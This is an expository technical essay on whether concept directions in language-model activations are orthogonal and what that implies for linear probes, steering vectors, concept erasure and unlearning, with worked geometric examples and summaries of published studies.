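# Orthogonality assumptions in probing, steering and unlearning

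## Concept directions and what orthogonality would guarantee

While a neural network runs, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Many methods for reading, changing or deleting what the network represents treat each concept, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as one direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers use these methods to test whether a language model treats a statement as true, to make a chat model refuse more or fewer requests, and to remove dangerous or private knowledge. The methods can isolate one concept only if its direction is orthogonal (at right angles) to the directions of other concepts. Otherwise, a change aimed at one concept also affects others.

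### Activations, angles and the linear representation hypothesis

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, called the activation. This vector is the state of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of what makes chat models refuse requests, reports that the vector has 1,536 numbers in the Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 in the one with 14 billion.

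The inner product u·v of two such vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the length of u is the square root of u·u. Dividing u·v by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between u and v. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two directions overlap when their inner product is not zero.

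The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors: the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman", as if one fixed vector turned male words into female ones. They count 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, is false, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, which covers only some features, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

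Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. In a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, the result depended on the choice of feature. Researchers first used linear methods to recover whether a stone was black or white, with only 62–75% accuracy. Linear methods recovered whether it was "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy, so the board was linearly readable in those terms.

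Researchers disagree about whether the linear representation hypothesis includes orthogonality. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three senses of "linear representation": all examples of a concept share one direction, a linear formula can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. Only the third involves other concepts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, treat the claim that other concepts stay unchanged as part of the hypothesis, and they dispute that claim. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists orthogonality as an extra property that is stronger than linearity and rarely perfect in practice. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear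 Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that none of the usual formulations needs an inner product, and that angles matter only in the evidence offered for them. It seems best to treat linearity and orthogonality as separate claims, because concepts can be perfectly linear and still be at any angle to each other.

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions, as Gao and colleagues point out, so if a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition), some of the concept directions must overlap.

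### Reading, averaging, adding and projecting

Most of the methods combine four operations. Let h be an activation.

A linear probe is a weight vector w, usually fitted to labelled examples, that scores an activation h for the concept as w·h. Many probes also add a constant and convert the result to a probability, but neither step changes the direction of w.

The mean difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋, is the average of h over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it, and it requires no fitting. When the examples with the concept are requests a model should refuse and the others are harmless requests, v is the refusal direction.

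Steering replaces h by h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength.

Orthogonal projection replaces h with h − v(v·h), with v scaled to length 1. The subtracted term is the part of h along v, so the result's dot product with v is v·h − v·h = 0. Applying this projection throughout a running model is called directional ablation.

Researchers often use the same mean-difference vector for both adding and projecting. Yao and colleagues observe that the well-known 2024 work on a single refusal direction did this, although adding depends on the vector's length and projecting does not. Success in both uses is therefore evidence about two slightly different objects, the vector with its length and the direction alone.

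### What a right angle buys

Suppose that something reads a second concept along a vector r. It could be a researcher's probe or a later layer of the model. Steering along v changes that reading as follows:

r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

The unwanted change is α(r·v). It is the same for every activation and grows in proportion to the steering strength, and it vanishes at all strengths only if r and v are orthogonal. For projection the corresponding line is

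r·(h − v(v·h)) = r·h − (r·v)(v·h)

Here the damage also depends on h. It is small when h hardly expresses v and grows as h expresses v more strongly. Again, only r·v = 0 protects every activation.

Let concept A have direction a = (1, 0) and concept B have direction b = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Adding 2a to any activation raises its reading along b by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, even if the edit was meant to change only A. Projecting a out of the activation h = b, which consists purely of B, leaves (0, 0.8) and lowers the reading along b from 1 to 0.64. If a and b were orthogonal, neither edit would change the reading along b.

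The overlap between a and b also distorts reading. Write a general activation as x units of A plus y units of B, h = xa + yb. The reading along a is x + 0.6y, which mixes the two amounts. The vector that returns x alone is p = (1, −0.75), because p·a = 1 and p·b = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Its partner for B is q = (0, 1.25), with q·a = 0 and q·b = 1. So the best probe for A tilts away from b, just enough to cancel B's contribution, instead of pointing along a. Because p has length 1.25, it amplifies random noise in the activation by a quarter more than a does.

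Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the same distinction using the concepts "cat" and "happy", and build a theory on it. Each concept has a representation vector, which the network adds to the activation when the concept is present, and a probe vector, which recovers how much of the concept is present. For accurate readings, each probe vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' representation vectors, but the representation vectors don't need to be orthogonal to each other. They construct a case in which all representation vectors point in almost the same direction, yet every concept can be read with small error as long as few are present at once. Such arrangements need long vectors. If both kinds of vector have length at most 1, then as the reading error shrinks to zero, each concept's two vectors converge to the same vector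 and different concepts become orthogonal.

In the example, adding 2a moved the reading along b by 1.2 but does not change the reading along q, since q·a = 0. Projecting a out of b also leaves the reading along q at 1. Whether concept B is damaged depends on which vector the rest of the model uses to read it, and the cosine between a and b does not determine that. A cosine of 0.6 between two concept directions therefore suggests possible interference but does not measure it.

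The reverse mistake is to steer with a probe. Adding p to an activation raises the amount of A by about 1.56 and lowers the amount of B by about 0.94, even though p reads A without picking up any B. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) explains that, in general, a probe maps activations to numbers, and using it as a displacement is valid only where Euclidean geometry is the right one. Yet probe weights and steering vectors are arrays of the same size, and Yao and colleagues find that researchers use them interchangeably.

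### Four meanings of "orthogonal"

The word covers at least four conditions, and arguments in this field often slide from one to another.

In the simplest sense, two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle in the model's ordinary coordinates, u·v = 0. A reported cosine of zero means they are orthogonal in this sense, which guarantees the two identities above at the layer where the cosine was measured. Sometimes orthogonality is only a convention. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits a concept's direction into a part common to several settings and a part specific to each, and requires the parts to be orthogonal so that the split is unique. The method does not assume that the true directions are orthogonal.

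Directions that are not orthogonal can become orthogonal after a change of coordinates. If p·h and q·h are the new coordinates, a becomes (1, 0) and b becomes (0, 1). This change has to stretch or shear the space because, as *ConceptBasis* (2026) notes, rotations preserve all angles. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise pictures an overlapping second feature as a shear of the orthogonal case. Such a change exists for any two non-parallel directions, so saying that they are orthogonal in some coordinates adds nothing. The claim becomes informative when one change of coordinates has to work for many concepts, or when the change is chosen on independent grounds. For example, whitening gives the data equal variance in every direction and no correlations, and the causal inner product of Park and colleagues makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary freely of each other.

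Park and colleagues give a reason to prefer coordinates other than the model's own in the last layer, where the model compares its activation with a vector for each word in the vocabulary. Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the activations to compensate changes the angles but leaves every output probability the same. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not single out one set of angles. Yao and colleagues find a similar freedom inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, so the angle between two vectors there is not a property of the function that the model computes.

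Statistical correlation describes how two readings vary together over a body of text. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the readings r·h and v·h are uncorrelated when r·(Σv) = 0. This condition is equivalent to r·v = 0 for every pair of directions only if the data vary equally in all directions. Suppose that in the example the amounts x and y vary independently, with equal spread. The readings along the two orthogonal coordinate axes, x + 0.6y and 0.8y, then have a correlation of about 0.51. The probes p and q have uncorrelated readings, x and y, even though their cosine is −0.6. If the data are normally distributed, uncorrelated readings are also independent, and *CausalAdv* (2021) uses an inner product weighted by the covariance to obtain this independence. With other distributions, uncorrelated readings can be dependent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) gives the case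 of vectors spread evenly over a sphere, where readings along two perpendicular axes are dependent because a large value of one limits how large the other can be.

Correlation between A and B especially affects the mean difference. Suppose that B is present in 75% of the examples with A and 25% of those without. The mean difference is then a + 0.5b = (1.3, 0.4), whose cosine with b is 0.81 instead of 0.6. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this contamination by factors that happen to occur together in the dataset. The contamination would occur even if the concepts were orthogonal.

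The strongest condition is the absence of causal influence, meaning that changing one concept leaves the other unchanged in everything the model computes afterward. This is usually what people want from an intervention, but orthogonality guarantees it only until the next non-linear step. For example, a unit in a later layer might activate when two orthogonal directions are both active, and write its output along the first. Removing the second direction would then change the activation along the first. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports an effect of this kind between orthogonal refusal directions in real models. A correlation between the orthogonal parts of an activation also does not show that one influences the other. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) points out that they can be correlated merely because the same context produced both.

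### Which condition each method needs

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) calls the linear representation hypothesis the implicit foundation of probing, steering and concept erasure. These three methods have different geometric requirements.

A probe can classify correctly even when concept directions overlap, because its weights can tilt away from the concept's direction to compensate. This makes it risky to treat the weights as the concept's direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explicitly makes the assumption needed to do so, which is that a well-trained classifier's weights align with the concept direction when interference between concepts is minimal. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use hypothetical data to show how a second,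 non-orthogonal feature breaks this alignment, and they prefer the mean difference for finding the direction.

Erasure aims to remove one concept and leave the others intact, and only the second aim depends on orthogonality. Projecting out the difference between the two groups' means makes those means equal, which is enough to remove all linearly readable information about the concept, whatever its angle to other concept directions. Leaving the other concepts intact requires either orthogonal directions or an oblique projection, which compensates for overlap by adjusting other components as well. Even when both aims are met, the model may not be able to use what is left. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the projected vector may not land anywhere meaningful in activation space, and reports that one model produced nonsense.

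Steering has a stricter requirement, which is that the steering vector must be orthogonal to the vectors along which later layers read everything else. Nobody has a list of those vectors. Even this orthogonality would protect the other concepts only up to the next non-linear step, so steering ultimately requires causal independence.

Unlearning usually changes the model's weights, so the relevant orthogonality is between the weight update and the layer's inputs. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, an update ΔW leaves the output for h unchanged exactly when (ΔW)h = 0, which means every row of ΔW is orthogonal to h. Methods that project updates away from retained knowledge try to meet this condition for all inputs from the retain set, the data on which the model should stay the same. If the knowledge to be forgotten produces activations in the same directions as the retain set,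 the condition blocks the update that would have removed it.

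## Whether concept directions are orthogonal in trained models

Concept directions in superposition cannot all be exactly orthogonal, but even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. The important question for trained models is therefore which pairs of concepts overlap more than random vectors would, and why.

### The random baseline

If two vectors of length 1 are each equally likely to point anywhere in a space of d dimensions, their cosine averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d. To derive this, we can rotate the space until the second vector lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the first vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's coordinates sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. For the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, where d is 4,096, the cosine's typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

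Random directions in a high-dimensional space are very unlikely to have large cosines with each other. 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions form about 5 billion pairs, and on average fewer than one pair has a cosine outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1. For any fixed tolerance, the number of directions whose pairwise cosines can all stay within it grows exponentially with the dimension d.

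These small overlaps add up, however. If k other concepts are active at strength 1 and have random directions, some raise a concept's reading and others lower it, so the total error is typically about √(k/d), which is 0.16 for 100 active concepts and 0.49 for 1,000. If 100 overlaps of 0.016 all had the same sign, they would total 1.6, which exceeds the concept's own contribution of 1. Similarly, an edit that adds a vector of length 1 along one concept's direction shifts the reading of each of N others by about 0.016, and the squares of these shifts sum to about N/d. By that measure, the unintended shifts together exceed the intended one when there are more concepts than dimensions.

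### Superposition

A network can tolerate this interference if few concepts are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies the trade-off in very small networks. The input x is a list of n features, each of which is usually zero. The network compresses x to m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero.

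Without the ReLU, the trained network gave orthogonal directions to the m most important features and did not represent the rest. With the ReLU and rarely active features, it stored more than m features along overlapping directions. In the smallest example, two features share one dimension, with weights 1 and −1. If only the first is active, the second reads as negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduces this two-feature result exactly.

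In a toy model studied by Elhage and colleagues, five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features mostly formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, and the groups appeared to occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces. Most pairs of features had no overlap and a few had very large overlaps, whereas random vectors have small overlaps spread evenly over all pairs. An average cosine near zero would not reveal this difference. Elhage and colleagues suspect that part of this neat geometry is specific to their toy model.

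They also found that, as superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to mislead them. Such a change can affect many slightly overlapping features at once.

Correlations between features changed how their directions were arranged. Features that always became active together received orthogonal directions when there was room. With less room, their directions were side by side, and with less still, the network kept only the features' sum. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions. In a larger network with two sets of co-occurring features, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

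This arrangement works well for reading features, because those that appear together barely interfere with each other. It protects interventions less well, because the overlaps are between features that rarely appear together in ordinary data, and steering can add a feature to an activation where it would never have occurred. If A and B share a dimension with weights 1 and −1, adding A to an activation that expresses B cancels B. Interference also affects attempts to explain a model through its weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider it a central problem in moving from explaining single outputs to explaining the whole model.

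### An inner product that makes unrelated concepts orthogonal

All of this assumes the ordinary inner product, but training does not fix the angles at a model's last layer. Park and colleagues therefore constructed a different inner product for that layer. They define a binary concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male–female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male–female and English–French are separable because their values combine into "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word cannot be in French and Russian at once.

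The model scores each possible next word y by λ·γ(y), where λ is the last-layer activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector, then converts the scores to probabilities. For any invertible matrix A, the change of coordinates described earlier replaces γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ, which leaves every score the same. A concept's direction u is a difference between output vectors, so it becomes Au, and the inner product of two concept directions changes from u·v to (Au)·(Av). Whether this matters depends on which representations count as the same, and Yao and colleagues use that criterion to classify versions of the linear representation hypothesis. If all invertible changes of coordinates are allowed, the cosine between two concept directions is meaningless without a reason to prefer one inner product.

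Park and colleagues argue that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal, and they call any inner product that makes them so a causal inner product. Since the definition requires orthogonality, the test is whether a single inner product can achieve it for many pairs of concepts. If one does, it also converts each concept's output direction into a steering vector whose ordinary inner product with the output direction of every separable concept is zero. This is the condition r·v = 0 for steering without side effects, where v is the steering vector and r is the separable concept's output direction.

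To find such an inner product, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of candidates, and they use the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then taking the ordinary inner product. The derivation leaves d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing.

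They tested the result on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including verb endings, plurals, gender, capitalisation and four pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions fell into groups of related concepts, such as those about verbs or languages. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own. The concept of going from a thing to one of its parts had no common direction.

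The steering vectors worked roughly as predicted. Adding enough of the male–female vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The same vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" in other contexts but left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged.

Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also close to orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, but it did worse than the whitened one on particular concepts. It gave word frequency large overlaps with many unrelated concepts and missed the overlap between English–French and other language pairs. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning, while the whitened one still did. Raw cosines near zero in one model are therefore weak evidence about other models.

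The results also cover only the last layer and concepts that pairs of single words can express. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer models and erase concepts, to future work. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless builds on the construction, starting from the same change of coordinates.

### Why training might produce right angles

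It is odd that the ordinary inner product worked at all in LLaMA-2 if training leaves the angles undetermined. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) offers an explanation based on an idealised model of language. In it, every next word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of them and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

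Their theorem concerns two concepts, i and j, that no chain of statistical dependence connects. It assumes that every combination of concept values can occur, that the training data cover all combinations and contexts, and that the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly. Under these assumptions, if two words differ only in concept i, the difference between their output vectors is orthogonal to the change in the activation when the context determines the value of j.

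The log-odds between the two words equal the inner product of the activation with the difference between the words' unembedding vectors. If settling concept j leaves the log-odds unchanged, the resulting change in the activation must be orthogonal to that difference.

This links an output direction to an activation direction. For two output directions to be orthogonal, each concept must also have the same direction among the activations as among the output vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent (the standard training procedure) aligns the two directions. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between them was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, they matched only partially. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that two of their assumptions can fail in real language models: that the two directions match, and that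 each word corresponds to a single combination of concepts.

In the simulations, even concepts that depended on each other received nearly orthogonal directions when there were enough dimensions, a result the theorem does not cover. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the vectors become long. The inner product between a concept's own two vectors has to be large, while the inner products between different concepts often have to stay small, so the cosines between different concepts shrink towards zero. If this explanation is correct, orthogonality between two learned directions is not evidence that the model represents the concepts as unrelated.

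### The whitening objection

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about the whitened inner product. It mainly criticizes *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method from contrasts such as male–female to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". According to that theory, the direction for "animal" is orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and sibling categories form the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a triangle or pyramid. Park and colleagues checked this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

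Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on different words. They expected words for joy to have negative readings along the sadness direction, but the readings scattered around zero, much as if the two concepts were unrelated. They also made five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". These categories produced the same right angles and polytopes. The animal categories also produced them when the researchers replaced the trained output vectors with random numbers.

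An example with six tokens, a to f, shows why. In six dimensions, whitening can make their vectors exactly orthogonal, so that a becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Suppose an invented category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its subcategory, "lant", contains only a. The average vector for "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the step from there to "lant" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). The inner product of these two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the supposed law of hierarchies holds even though these categories are meaningless.

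Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors exactly orthogonal. But random vectors in high dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, and Golechha and colleagues argue that only inner products clearly below 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, would show more orthogonality than expected by chance.

The nonsense categories are more convincing than the emotions, because words for joy and sadness occur in similar sentences and it is not obvious that their vectors should point in opposite directions in any coordinates. A reader who commented on the critique argued that the "animal" direction is an average that already includes the mammals, so the position of the mammals in the original plot follows from how the axes were computed. If so, neither the animals nor the nonsense words could have produced a very different plot. Park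 and colleagues did not reply in that discussion.

The critique undermines the right angles and polytopes of the 2025 paper as evidence of how models organise categories. It also weakens the near-zero values among the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, since unrelated directions would have given similar values by default. Other results survive:

- The proof that training does not fix the angles at the last layer is algebra and does not depend on any measurement.
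- For nearly all 27 concepts, the word pairs lined up with their common direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. High dimension alone would not cause this.
- Random vectors would not form blocks of overlapping verb and language concepts. The informative entries in that comparison are the large ones.

If two directions are orthogonal by chance, an edit along one affects the other no more than it would if training had separated them, so the critique does not show that edits are riskier than they seemed. The risk comes from pairs that are less orthogonal than chance would predict, and in LLaMA-2 those were mostly concepts with related meanings.

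### Orthogonal directions and independent readings

A classifier can depend on a concept even if its weight vector is orthogonal to the concept's direction. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* proves that, in three or more dimensions, orthogonality between the two vectors is not equivalent to statistical independence between the classifier's output and the concept's reading.

The earlier example of concepts A and B showed both failures, because readings along the orthogonal coordinate axes were correlated and readings from the overlapping probes p and q were independent.

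After whitening, orthogonal directions have uncorrelated readings, but only over the data used to compute the covariance. Park and colleagues computed it over the vocabulary, counting each word once, so two concepts that are orthogonal under their inner product have uncorrelated readings over that list of words. In ordinary text the readings can still be correlated, for instance if French passages mention men more often than English ones do.

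### How correlations in the data shape the angles

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) measured how correlations in real text affect superposition. The researchers trained networks with the same design as Elhage and colleagues' on WikiText-103, a large text collection. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The features are the words themselves, so the researchers know exactly what the network should represent.

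In these networks, overlap can be useful. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and their directions overlap, so when "December" is present it strengthens the reading of "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The directions for the months form a circle in calendar order, a pattern researchers have also found in language models. No two of these directions were orthogonal, but a linear formula still recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

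A network can rely heavily on surrounding words to reconstruct a word. One network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. Removing the directions of those surrounding words would therefore also worsen the reconstruction of "Beatles".

Prieto and colleagues attribute the overlap to the smaller weights it requires. Storing n features separately and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that total about n, compared with m for storing only the m main patterns of co-occurrence. Networks tend to store these patterns when they have few dimensions or are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions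 and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

Words became more orthogonal as the networks grew, but not all at the same size. The months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. A single network can thus contain both kinds of geometry, so a cosine measured for one group of concepts does not carry over to another.

This seems to conflict with Elhage and colleagues' finding that co-occurring features get orthogonal directions when the model has enough dimensions, but the data differ. In their experiments, features switched on together but took unrelated values, so a few shared patterns could not summarise them. Such patterns summarise word counts in real text much better.

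Regular shapes can also arise without any correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, on data in which no two cities were correlated. The network arranged the cities like a map because the task requires their coordinates. Two city vectors are close because the cities are close on the map, not because the network had too few dimensions to separate them.

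Related concepts may also overlap because of something they share. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, examined this in CLIP, a model that links text to images. They projected "purple" and "vegetable" out of the vectors for "eggplant" and for randomly chosen test words. The remaining "eggplant" vector had a low average cosine with the remaining test-word vectors. Two concepts can therefore overlap in the raw activations but be nearly orthogonal once their common part is removed.

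The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that features that tend to be active together also lie close together, far more than they would if placed at random. The features also spread much further in some directions than in others, and this unevenness is greatest in the middle layers. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues on similar grounds that describing a model's features as some nearly orthogonal set is not enough, because the position of each feature matters.

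Angles measured between dictionary directions describe the dictionary, which may differ from what the model uses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* finds that opposite pairs in superposition can lead a sparse autoencoder to learn features with no causal effect. The angle between two directions can suggest where an edit will have side effects, but researchers have to make the edit to check.

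## Linear probes when concepts overlap

A probe tilts its weights to compensate for overlap between concepts, so a good detector can be a poor steering vector. When two concepts tend to occur together in the training data, tilting fails to separate them, and the probe responds to both.

### The Fisher discriminant

Suppose that labelled examples fall into two classes, with and without concept A. Let Δμ be the mean difference between the classes, and let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. If a probe has weights w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within each class have variance w·(Σ_W w). A good detector makes the gap large compared with the spread, so it maximises

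(w·Δμ)² / (w·(Σ_W w))

Setting the gradient of this ratio to zero shows that Σ_W w must be a multiple of Δμ. The length of w does not affect the ratio, so the solution is

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

This vector is the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction.

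In the earlier example, concept A had direction a = (1, 0) and concept B had direction b = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the classes differ on average only in A, so Δμ = a, and that within each class the amounts of A and B vary independently with variance 1. Then Σ_W has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying the inverse by a gives (1, −0.75), which is the earlier probe p that detected A without B. The mean difference a also detects A, but less well. Both probes separate the class averages by one unit, but the variance within each class is 1.36 for a and 1 for p, because p cancels the variation in B.

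Steering with p raises A but lowers B by 0.6 units for every unit of A it adds. The 0.6 is the cosine between a and b, and the same rule holds for any two directions of length 1, so the more they overlap, the more steering with the probe lowers B. Adding a instead would have raised A without changing the amount of B.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues described this difference in 2014 for models that decode brain recordings. A decoder's weights are a filter, chosen partly to suppress other variation in the data. The pattern is the change in the data that accompanies the signal. They multiply the weights by the covariance of the data to get the pattern. In the example, Σ_W p = (1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which equals a. Using the covariance of all the data, including the gap between the classes, gives a longer vector in the same direction.

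Marks and Tegmark used two vectors to study truthfulness in language models. They intervened with the mean difference and classified with the mean difference corrected by the inverse covariance.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a theorem that supports using the mean difference for steering. Given pairs of activations with and without a behaviour, adding the mean difference to the activations without it brings them closer to their partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other constant vector. This is because the mean of a set of vectors minimises the mean squared distance to them. The theorem is about the activations and does not directly establish how the model then behaves.

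Im and Li also tested steering vectors on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering with the mean difference worked better than steering with a classifier's weights for all seven. For refusal, the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the mean difference and 80% with the classifier's weights. For self-awareness, the figures were 80% and 36%. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from that of its length. In their illustration, the classifier's vector points roughly the right way but is much too short, and they allowed multipliers of at most 3, which may not have made up for the difference.

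### Probing and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, remove this problem by comparing directions at a fixed side effect. They also test the directions in between, using the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where I is the identity matrix and w_λ has length 1. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and the covariance correction grows as λ shrinks. They state λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-concept example τ is 1, and the family runs from (1, −0.75) at λ = 0 through about (1, −0.29) at τ and (1, −0.05) at 10τ to (1, 0). In real models λ cannot be zero, because the researchers have fewer examples than dimensions and Σ_W then has no inverse.

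The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The probing score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the concept outscores a randomly chosen non-example, so 0.5 is chance. The steering score is how much more likely true answers became relative to the best false one, or positive words relative to negative ones. Each steering effect was measured at the strength where the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences had changed by a small fixed amount, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more on neutral text.

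In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference, between 10τ and 316τ. The mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. In Gemma, the mean difference barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.596) but still steered it. The direction at τ changed the truthfulness of answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

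Sadeghi and Becker can largely predict this from geometry by assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference. The directions at the probe end have a cosine of just 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. Under the side-effect limit, pushes along them can be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which is too little to make up for the poor alignment. Curves calculated this way correlate with the measured ones at 0.91 or more.

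The separation also held in 59 of 60 combinations when they repeated the test at ten depths in each model. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Their rule allowed the best ranges for probing and steering to overlap, but the ranges did not overlap in 55 of the 59 cases.

The best steering direction was less stable than the separation. For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction clearly did best at the main layer, though some did at other layers. The evidence supports moving away from the probe when steering,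 but not any particular point between the probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also tested only directions calculated from the formula, not probes trained in the usual way.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

Steering vectors and probes must also be converted differently when moved from one model to another. Suppose a matrix M converts activations of model 1 into approximate activations of model 2, and N converts them back. A steering vector v is a displacement, so it becomes Mv. A probe w scores activations of model 1, so to score an activation h of model 2, we first convert it to Nh. Since w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, the probe becomes Nᵀw.

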